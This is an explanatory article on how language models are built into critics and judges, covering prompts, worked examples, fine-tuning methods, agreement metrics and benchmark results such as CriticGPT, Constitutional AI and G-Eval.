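# How language models are made into critics: instructions, examples and fine-tuning

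## What a critic model is and how it gets its criteria

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique, which describes what is wrong with the answer. Some critics add a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "incorrect", or a choice between two answers. Developers show critiques to the people who grade a model's answers, feed them back to the model for a second attempt, or turn them into a training signal. A critic needs criteria, the standards for judging whether an answer is good or bad. Developers can write the criteria into the critic's instructions, show the critic worked examples, or train the criteria into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text.

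### Critics and their neighbours

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) defines a critic as a model that takes a question and an answer and produces a text pointing out errors in the answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives the same definition as a formula, c = π(x, y), where x is the question, y the answer, π the critic and c the critique.

One example from McAleese and colleagues is small enough to follow in full. It comes from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained on human ratings of critiques. The task asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". GPT-4 wrote an answer that comes down to this:

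```
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The second line simplifies the path, so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd", and the function rejects it. But `startswith` only compares characters, so "/safedir_other/x" passes because its first eight characters match the permitted folder's name, and the function opens a file it should have protected. CriticGPT commented on that line that the check was insecure and could be bypassed using similarly named folders or symlinks (files that point to other files). It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole folder names.

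A scalar reward model reads the same question and answer and returns one number, say 0.3, that predicts how good people would find the answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. The 0.3 might reflect the hole in the path check or a lack of comments in the code, and the output doesn't show which.

A judge is a language model that people use mainly for its verdicts. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such models, sorts the verdicts into scores, rankings and selections of the best candidate. Many judges also write reasons for their verdicts, and a model that people use mainly for its reasons is called a critic.

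*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model that reads a question with two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and then names the better one. Such a model has the form of a critic, but its training commonly rewards only its choice of answer. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, so the model can earn its reward even when its critique is unreliable.

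A test program runs the function on a list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, without using a language model. It is exact on those inputs, which no critic is, but it gives no information about other inputs. A test suite that tries "/safedir/a.txt" and "/etc/passwd" would pass the faulty function. Adding "/safedir_other/x" would expose the fault, but whoever thinks to add it has already found the bug. A good critique can supply that input when the test writer hasn't thought of it.

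### Why people want critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how often paid workers found flaws in summaries, with and without a model's critiques. They asked some workers to write summaries of a text, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and to record what the flaw was. Other workers then searched the summaries for anything to criticise. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when shown eight critiques from a model. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the assisted workers had not simply accepted whatever the model offered.

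Reviewing code is no easier. The reviewers McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each answer, yet they caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. OpenAI also ran a critic over answers from ChatGPT's training data that one human grader had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, another person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of those cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When graders rechecked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they marked down only 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The models in both experiments are old, so their hit rates are a poor guide to current critics, but the human miss rates should be less out of date.

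The other reason is that a critique can be checked piece by piece. Saunders and colleagues make the general point that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A reader who doubts the comment on `open_safe` can call the function with "/safedir_other/x" and watch it open the file, which takes less than a minute and no security expertise, but has nothing to run to check the score 0.3. A critique with three claims can also be partly right, and the reader can keep the true claim and discard the other two. CriticGPT's critique of this function was partly right in this way. It also listed read-only file access as a problem, although the task didn't call for writing to files.

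The extent of this advantage is less certain. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look like a good critique of a poor one. Their workers agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about answers. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also tried critiques on hard competition programming problems. Reviewers had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct without running any code, and their choices were compared with the results of a test suite. Critiques made no significant difference because the critics could not spot the bugs, which left reviewers with nothing useful to verify. The test used an early critic of GPT-4's size and one critique per solution, and the researchers expected stronger critics to do better.

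### Prompts and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. Everything in the prompt shifts the probabilities of what follows, and researchers call this conditioning on the prompt. For example, an instruction to look for security holes makes sentences about security holes more likely. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its instructions don't carry over to the next prompt.

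Instructions and worked examples both influence a critic model without changing its weights, unlike tuning. In their survey, Li and colleagues call the use of instructions "rule augmentation" and the use of worked examples "demonstration", and treat both as separate from tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on texts that the developer would like it to have written. For a critic, each training example contains a question x, an answer y and a target critique c. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log π(cₜ | x, y, c₁…cₜ₋₁) over the critique's tokens cₜ, which makes the target critique more probable under the model π. Saunders and colleagues counted only the human-written tokens in this sum. The passage, the question and the answer under review served as context, and the model was not trained to reproduce them.

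Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The adapted model replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin tables that together hold far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Several adapters can share one backbone, the pretrained model underneath. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues train three adapters on the same frozen backbone: one is the generative reward model, one writes a rubric for each question, and one checks the critiques against that rubric. LoRA determines only which numbers are trained, so it can be combined with SFT and the methods that follow.

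Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. Each record has a better critique c⁺ and a worse one c⁻ for the same answer. The training program makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The quantity it minimises is

−log σ( β [ log π(c⁺)/π₀(c⁺) − log π(c⁻)/π₀(c⁻) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the program holds the model to its starting point. Someone has to decide which critique is better, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

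In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own critiques, each critique gets a score, called a reward, and the training program makes high-scoring critiques more probable. The reward can come from a person, a reward model trained on people's ratings, or a mechanical check. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one algorithm for this, limits how far one batch of critiques can shift the probability of any token. It usually also trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, so that only critiques that score above the estimate become more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several critiques of the same answer and uses their average reward as the estimate. If four critiques score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the program raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the last two by equal amounts.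 If all four score 0, the group provides no training signal, a problem that Li and colleagues had to design their method around.

### One criterion in three forms

Suppose a developer wants a critic to catch the mistake in `open_safe` and others like it. As an instruction, the criterion might read:

> Review the code. If it limits access to a folder, check whether it compares whole folder names or only leading characters. For each fault, quote the line and give an input that gets through.

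Anyone can read this instruction, dispute it and edit it. But it covers only what its author thought of, and it omits symlinks. A link inside "/safedir" that points elsewhere would satisfy the instruction and still leak a file. (CriticGPT's comment named symlinks, but `commonpath` on its own does not stop them either, because the code never checks where a link leads.) The instruction also doesn't specify how serious a fault must be before the critic mentions it, or what the critic should write when the code is sound.

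As a demonstration, the prompt would contain the task, the code of `open_safe`, and a critique that somebody has written for it:

> The check compares characters, so "/safedir_other/x" passes although it lies outside "/safedir". Compare whole folder names, for example with os.path.commonpath.

The new answer for the critic to review follows the example. It might be a function that admits computers from the network 10.1 by testing whether their address starts with "10.1". This wrongly admits 10.12.0.5, through the same mistake as in the example. The instruction above would not have covered this bug because it mentions only folders, but the example might well help the critic catch it. However, the critic has to infer the lesson from the example. It could conclude that prefixes need a boundary, or that `startswith` is always dangerous. Either conclusion would catch the network bug, but the second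 would also produce a false alarm on a harmless function that lists every file whose name starts with "draft_". The example also has features that its author never meant as criteria, such as two sentences of text and exactly one fault.

The training record can contain the very same words:

```
{"input":  [the task and the code of open_safe],
 "target": "The check compares characters, so ..."}
```

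SFT adjusts the weights until critiques like the target become likely, and afterwards the critic needs neither the rule nor the example in its prompt. For DPO, the record would also include a worse critique, such as the complaint about opening files only for reading. For RL, the developer replaces the target with a way of scoring critiques, such as a person's rating or a test of whether a function rewritten after the critique rejects "/safedir_other/x".

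A single training record barely changes the model's weights, so the critic has to learn its criterion from hundreds or thousands of them, and the criterion is never written down as a sentence that someone could read or correct. The critic also learns from how the records were selected. If every answer in the training set has a fault, the critic learns that every answer has one. Saunders and colleagues designed their critique task so that the model always had to criticize the summary, even a perfect one, and they used a separate yes-or-no probability to decide whether to ask for a critique.

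Developers can also combine instructions, examples and fine-tuning. OpenAI gave CriticGPT the same written prompt as the ordinary ChatGPT models it was compared with, so CriticGPT got its criteria from both the prompt and its training.

### A correct "this answer is wrong"

A model might read `open_safe` and write only "This answer is wrong". The sentence is true, and a loose definition would count it as a critique because it finds fault in natural language.

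A critique can be that short. For sums of two six-digit numbers, Saunders and colleagues accept critiques that only name one wrong digit and give the right one. "Wrong: /safedir_other/x gets in" would be a good critique of the function. But the bare sentence doesn't say what is wrong, and most definitions in the literature require a critique to do so. *Critique-RL* asks a critic both to assess correctness and to give constructive feedback, and the sentence does only the first. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) scores critiques on six qualities, including whether they are specific and actionable, and the sentence is neither. The scoring prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a critique with human-written ones, and a bare verdict would match none of the faults those critiques describe.

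Saunders and colleagues treat deciding whether an answer has flaws and writing down a flaw as separate tasks, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. They call the first, which has a yes-or-no output, "critiqueability" and the second the critique task. On summaries, their models were better at picking the stronger of two answers directly than by using the critiques they wrote, and larger models did not narrow the gap. One explanation they offer is that a model might correctly judge a summary to be flawed, without locating a flaw, because it recognises the style of a worker whose summaries tend to be poor. McAleese and colleagues also found that critics can catch flaws that classifiers miss. They trained models to classify code as tampered with or intact. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about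 54% of the time.

So the model that writes only "This answer is wrong" is a judge, and possibly an excellent one. A developer could use it to discard bad answers or to provide a reward in training. A programmer who gets its verdict on `open_safe` knows there is a fault but still has to find it.

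## What makes a critique reliable

A right verdict is only part of what people want from a critic. They usually want five things:

- The verdict is right.
- The claims in the critique are true.
- The critique covers the serious flaws.
- The critique is useful, meaning that it helps someone improve the answer or judge it better.
- The critic is repeatable, meaning that it gives the same verdict and the same claims when asked again.

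A critique can have any one of these qualities without another. The examples below all concern the two holes in `open_safe`: similarly named folders and links that lead outside.

| Present | Missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | True claims | "Incorrect: /safedir/../etc/passwd gets through." The function is faulty, but it rejects that path. |
| Right verdict | Coverage | "Incorrect: /safedir_other/x gets through." The critique omits links. |
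| Right verdict | Usefulness | "This answer is wrong." |
| Right verdict | Repeatability | The verdict is "incorrect" on this run and "correct" on the next. |
| True claims | Coverage | "The code has no comments." |
| True claims | Usefulness | "The check may not be safe in every case." |
| True claims | Repeatability | One run names the folder hole, the next names only links. |
| Coverage | Usefulness | Both holes appear, as items 31 and 38 of forty. The programmer stops at item ten. |
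| Coverage | Repeatability | One run finds both holes, the next finds one. |
| Usefulness | Repeatability | One run recommends `os.path.commonpath`, the next `Path.is_relative_to`. Either closes the folder hole. |

The properties overlap, since a critique can't cover a serious flaw without making at least one true claim. But real critics often do well on one and badly on another. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists marked whether each criticism was correct, then how much it mattered, then whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But its correct criticisms mattered more,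 averaging 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the human's. GPT-5.2 might therefore suit an author who can quickly dismiss a false criticism better than an editor who acts on criticisms without checking them.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged one property of critiques at a time to see how much each matters. They started with critiques in which trained annotators corrected a model's descriptions of videos. They then used a language model to add a false point to each critique, remove a needed correction, or keep the complaint but delete the fix, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white". They trained a model on each version and tested how often it could tell a corrected description from the original. The model trained on intact critiques was right 89.8% of the time.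 Accuracy fell to 67.2% without the fixes, 56.6% with omissions and 47.1% with false points, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Verdicts can also be useful without being especially accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts as the reward for training small models to answer medical and scientific questions. When the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, its scores from 0 to 10 matched the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, yet the models trained on the scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores probably helped because they separate answers that would otherwise tie and provide no training signal for GRPO.

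### Counting claims

Suppose a program that computes a shop's average sale has four flaws: it counts refunds as sales, adds dollars to euros, skips the last row of the file, and crashes when the file is empty. A critic makes five claims about the program. Three correctly identify the first three flaws, and the other two are false.

Precision is the share of the critic's claims that are right, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic found, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines them into one number that is low if either is low:

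F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues write this quantity as 2M/(a + h), where M is the amount of matching, a the number of claims and h the number of items on the human list. That gives 6/9, again 0.67. Their method pairs each claim with at most one item, so a critic gains nothing by describing the refund problem three times.

F1 is also low for a critic that lists every possible flaw. If a critic makes twenty claims and only four are correct, one for each of the four flaws, its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.20 and its F1 is 0.33. However, the basic formula weights all flaws equally, so missing the skipped row lowers the score as much as missing the mixed currencies.

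A bigger difficulty is where the list of real flaws comes from. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses a reference critique only for recall. For precision, a model checks whether each claim is factual, even if the reference doesn't mention it. The scoring prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead bases precision on matches with human critiques, so a true claim that no human made lowers the score.

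That choice can matter a lot. In Kim and colleagues' data, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the paper, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. So about a fifth of all the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct but would have counted as false alarms if scored against the human reviews. Recall has a similar problem, because one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another had raised. A critic with low recall against a single person's review may just have noticed other things.

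### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how often a judge's verdicts agree with people's. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which both give the same label, and it is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If people call 90 of 100 answers sound, a judge that calls all 100 sound agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 answers they found faulty.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety and 72.4% a tie on truthfulness. A rule that always gives the most common label would have been right 66.0% of the time across all criteria. Only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%.

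Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if both raters handed out labels at random, each at their usual rates. For the judge that calls everything sound, both numbers are 0.90 and kappa is 0. Now take a judge that calls ten answers faulty, of which only two are among the ten that people called faulty. It agrees with people on 84 answers, but chance alone would give 82, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. Perfect agreement gives 1.

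Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, and on a rating scale it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. A judge that gives every answer exactly two points more than people do has a correlation of 1 with them, even though it never gives the same score. Such a judge is fine for ranking answers, but not for deciding which ones pass a fixed mark.

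Kappa can mislead in the other direction, by making agreement look too low. When two scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness in 85.8% of 908 cases, but kappa was only 0.28. Most criticisms were correct, so the formula attributed most of the agreement to chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes less chance agreement when labels are lopsided, was 0.82. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the right labels are known. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty answers that a judge catches and the share of sound answers that it passes, so a judge that calls every answer sound scores 50%.

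Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' choices 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.51, the highest of any judge. The researchers attribute such gaps to chance agreement. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts called ties. If the experts and the judge each picked the first answer half the time, correcting for chance would lower 84.9% only to a kappa of about 0.70.

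A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input, but it could do that by always picking the first answer, regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet when it was shown every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

They also ran their judges at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token at every step. They cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

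All of these figures are for verdicts. Two runs can reach the same verdict without sharing any claims. A researcher could measure how much their claims overlap by treating one run's critique as the reference for the other and computing F1.

### How researchers have graded critiques

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large attempt to evaluate critiques. It has about 100 inputs for each of nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and coding, with answers of low, medium and high quality. GPT-4 drafted a reference critique for each answer, and people corrected it. GPT-4 then graded critiques written by other models from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. The benchmark covered 35 models, some of which gave only scores.

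The team also compared GPT-4's grades with human grades. The rank correlation, which uses the order of the scores rather than their size, was 0.66 when GPT-4 had the reference and 0.47 when it didn't. The average for human graders was 0.79. GPT-4 also ranked first, with a score of 7.84, but it had drafted the references and given the grades, so its lead over the other models is somewhat suspect.

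Human annotators sorted the ways critiques failed, and the most common were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions. The researchers also tested how useful critiques were by having models revise mathematics and coding answers. One model, InternLM2-20B, produced passing revisions 10% of the time with its own critiques and 50.5% of the time with human-corrected ones. Part of that gap may come from leaked solutions, because GPT-4 had seen the right answers when it drafted the critiques that humans then corrected. Across all the models tested, revising after a self-written critique did slightly worse on these tasks than revising with no critique (13.0% against 14.4%). These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models.

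In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade critiques directly, without a reference critique. The critiques were of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, working on customer-service requests and data-science problems. Three judges reviewed every step and explained any error they flagged. Two of the judges were the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with high and low reasoning effort. Professional data scientists then read the whole run and gave each flag one of three labels. On 15 runs that all three annotators labelled, their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.78.

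| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| All | 1,131 | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

Qwen3 and the high-effort GPT-OSS appear about equally precise. But both judges reviewed the same runs, and GPT-OSS made 250 sound criticisms while Qwen3 made 148, so GPT-OSS must have missed fewer errors. The number of errors that both missed is unknown, because the annotators saw only runs with at least one flag and didn't look for errors the judges had overlooked. Counsel therefore measures the judges' precision but can only compare their recall.

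Critiques of photographs are harder to judge, since competent critics disagree about what a picture needs. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) had nine models critique photographs from 1,227 posts on a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each post had three critiques by other people, and the paper first scored the models by how similar their critiques were to these. One common measure of similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The models' critiques scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on this measure, while human critiques of the same photograph scored only 0.51 against each other.

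These scores don't show that the models matched human critics. When the researchers withheld the photograph and gave the models only the post's title and text, the scores fell by just 0.03 on average. A score that hardly depends on seeing the photograph can't be a good measure of how well someone has criticised it. Another measure, which counts shared sequences of words, rose from 0.101 to 0.163 for the model Gemma 4 when the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words instead of leaving the length open.

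Four models compared model-written critiques with human ones and chose the more useful in each pair, but they did not always agree. For critiques by the small model InternVL3-8B, GPT-4o preferred the model's critique in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 preferred it in 9% of the same pairs. All four judges preferred the critiques of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, in 85% to 99% of pairs. They also largely agreed on how similar two critiques were in substance, and usually rated the similarity low. Two human annotators rated similarity too, averaging 2.6 out of 5, though their agreement was weak (alpha = 0.43). The annotators did not judge usefulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Claude Opus 5 was closer to human opinion.

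### From agreement to trust

Developers often justify a critic by its agreement with people. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The judge's verdicts agree with people's verdicts on a test set.
2. The agreement is better than chance, and it will hold for the answers that the judge reviews next.
3. People's verdicts on these answers are right.
4. A judge that gives right verdicts also gives true reasons and covers the serious flaws.
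5. Therefore people can trust its critiques.

The first premise is a measurement. The second is often doubtful. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. A developer can at least test this premise on the task at hand. The third premise depends on the task. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

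The fourth premise fails even when the other three hold. A judge can choose the right answer of two for many different reasons, or by luck. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), two critiques reach the same correct verdict, but one gives none of the four reasons that people gave. In Counsel, judges were right that a step contained an error 844 times, but annotators found the explanation wrong or inadequate in 289 of those cases, about a third. Checking that the reasons support the verdict doesn't help much, since Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges also write coherent defences of verdicts that people reject.

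The fourth premise is more plausible in a weaker form, that models with better verdicts tend to write better critiques. In Lan and colleagues' main results, the same two of the thirteen models came first and second both for scoring single answers and for criticising them in writing. But Claude Instant came third for its critiques and only seventh for its scores. Agreement with people is a reasonable way to choose which critics to try first. To trust the critiques themselves, a developer still needs people to check a sample of the claims. This checking took the Counsel annotators twenty to thirty minutes per run.

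## Criteria written as instructions

The cheapest way to build a critic is to write a prompt for a model that already exists. A newspaper that wanted to check machine-written summaries of its articles could try this one:

> You check summaries for a newspaper. A summary must include the main event and state nothing the article doesn't support. List every fault. Quote the words at fault and the sentence in the article that shows the problem. If you find no faults, write "No faults". Then give a score: 3 for no faults, 2 for minor faults only, 1 if a statement is false or the main event is missing.

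The first line gives the model a role, the second gives the criteria, the third specifies the form of the critique, and the last sets the scale.

Giving a model a role can unintentionally change the criteria it applies. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that researchers have had models grade students' essays in the role of an English teacher, although the guidelines for some of those essays say the human graders should not be teachers.

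The word "Then" in the last line also matters. A model writes one token at a time, so a score at the end can depend on the faults the model has just listed. If the score comes first, the easiest list to write is one that justifies it. The order probably matters less for a model that reasons privately before it answers.

Writing reasons first can improve a model's verdicts, but it can also make them overconfident. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models pick the better of two replies in 438 comparisons, and the larger models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. However, the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probability of that choice close to 100% even in doubtful cases. Training on these verdicts worked better after the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

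The format can also lead a model to give a verdict that contradicts its explanation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a criterion from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for grading the replies. The criterion passes a reply only if it asks the user no follow-up questions, and the reply they used consisted entirely of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the reply should fail, but its verdict was "criteria_met: true", apparently because it took "met" to mean that the fault was present. Wording the criterion positively, or using the labels "pass" and "fail", might have prevented this.

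Han and Kim also found that asking only for a score matched physicians' verdicts better than using the official HealthBench grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict. On a sample of about 650 replies, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" was 0.68 with the score-only prompt and 0.62 with the official one. The two prompts differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking for an explanation makes grading less accurate.

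### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label the harm. They wrote 16 principles, each made up of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers a question designed to draw out something harmful. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
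2. A program draws one of the 16 principles at random and adds its critique request to the conversation. One such request asks for specific ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal.
3. The model writes a critique: hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
4. The program adds the matching revision request, which asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
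5. The model writes a new answer that advises against the hacking.

The program repeated steps 2 to 5, with a fresh draw each time, until each question had four revisions. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the questions and the revised answers. They used the critiques only to produce better revisions and left them out of this training data.

The team varied the criticism by drawing principles at random, some of which covered harm in general and others particular kinds of harm. But using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revisions were.

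The instructions were not quite enough by themselves. The model sometimes lost track of its task and wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, or the reverse. The team fixed this by putting worked examples of both in the prompt, all in the same format. These examples probably conveyed some criteria as well. The critique request quoted above presupposes that the answer is harmful, but in two of the five examples the critique finds nothing wrong and the revision repeats the answer word for word. The examples therefore permit approval, which the request on its own doesn't. (They also contain errors. One critique describes arson as something that "should be condoned".)

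A published sample shows how the critiques could go wrong. The model was asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique reasonably objected that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision removed the advice. The second critique called the new answer perfect, but the model still reworded it slightly. The third said the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the final revision dropped the point about the law. The principle drawn at that step may have concerned children, in which case the fault lay with the criterion rather than the critic, but readers can't tell because the sample leaves out the requests.

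Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were needed. They skipped steps 2 and 3 and went directly to the revision request. A reward model trained on people's judgements of harm then scored both kinds of revision. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for small models, but there was hardly any difference for large ones, up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers also read samples from the largest model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

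The revision request already contains the criterion, so a model that can apply it doesn't need to write out the faults first. The scores therefore measure how well the whole prompt works, and the only evidence about the critiques themselves is the researchers' reading of samples. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique is a poor guide to why the model changed its answer. These models were from 2022, but Lan and colleagues later found much the same for mathematics and code, where models' own critiques didn't improve their revisions.

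### Evaluation steps

Short criteria omit detail, which a developer can ask the model to supply. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and a definition of a criterion such as coherence, followed by the heading "Evaluation Steps:". GPT-4 continued with a short procedure: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, then assign a score from 1 to 5. The prompt for every summary included these steps. The model then filled in a form with scores only, so G-Eval is a judge and produces no critiques.

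The steps made little difference. The rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's ratings of news summaries averaged 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Averaging several scores for each summary helped about as much, raising the correlation from 0.502 to 0.514. Model judges tend to repeat the same whole number, which produces ties, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each summary and took the mean. If 12 of the 20 are 3 and the other 8 are 4, the summary gets 3.4.

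In 2026, Han and Kim reran the G-Eval prompts, without the averaging, on a panel of five newer judges that included Claude Opus 5.5. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters order every pair of items the same way and 0 if they agree only as often as they disagree. The panel's average score reached almost the same τ with the G-Eval prompts (0.506) as with the guidelines written for the human annotators (0.501).

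### Itemised criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for each of 1,100 questions, whereas a constitution applies the same few principles to every answer. Professionals in law and finance wrote the rubrics, each with 10 to 30 items. Each item had to check exactly one thing, include all the information needed to judge it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the result. Items could also describe faults. For one question, the item "The response discusses IRC Section 355" counted against an answer because that section of the US tax code was irrelevant.

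Two experts and three judges marked each item as present or absent in answers to 101 of the questions. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at 0.605 and 0.603, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less, at 0.535. This is a modest standard, because even the experts were well short of full agreement on items chosen for their objectivity.

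These figures are for verdicts on single items. A list of the items that an answer failed could serve as a fairly good critique, because an expert wrote every line. But the expert has done the harder part of the criticism by working out beforehand what could be wrong with an answer to that question. If an answer brings in some other irrelevant section of the tax code, the judge has no item for that mistake.

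### Changing the wording

Huynh and colleagues changed rubrics in several ways and measured how closely the verdicts of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, matched people's. The models graded school essays and judged how well other models had followed instructions. The researchers mainly concluded that examples and added context tend to help and that complexity hurts.

The largest effect came from asking about one criterion at a time. In the instruction-following task, the judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply. When it answered the whole list at once, τ was 0.17 for both models. With a separate prompt for each question, τ rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. The judges were heavily biased towards "yes" when they answered the questions together, possibly because their early answers influenced the later ones.

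Examples and context helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion. On word choice in one set of essays, they raised GPT-4o's τ from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. Llama's other results were mixed. A developer can't assume that a prompt change that helps one model will help another.

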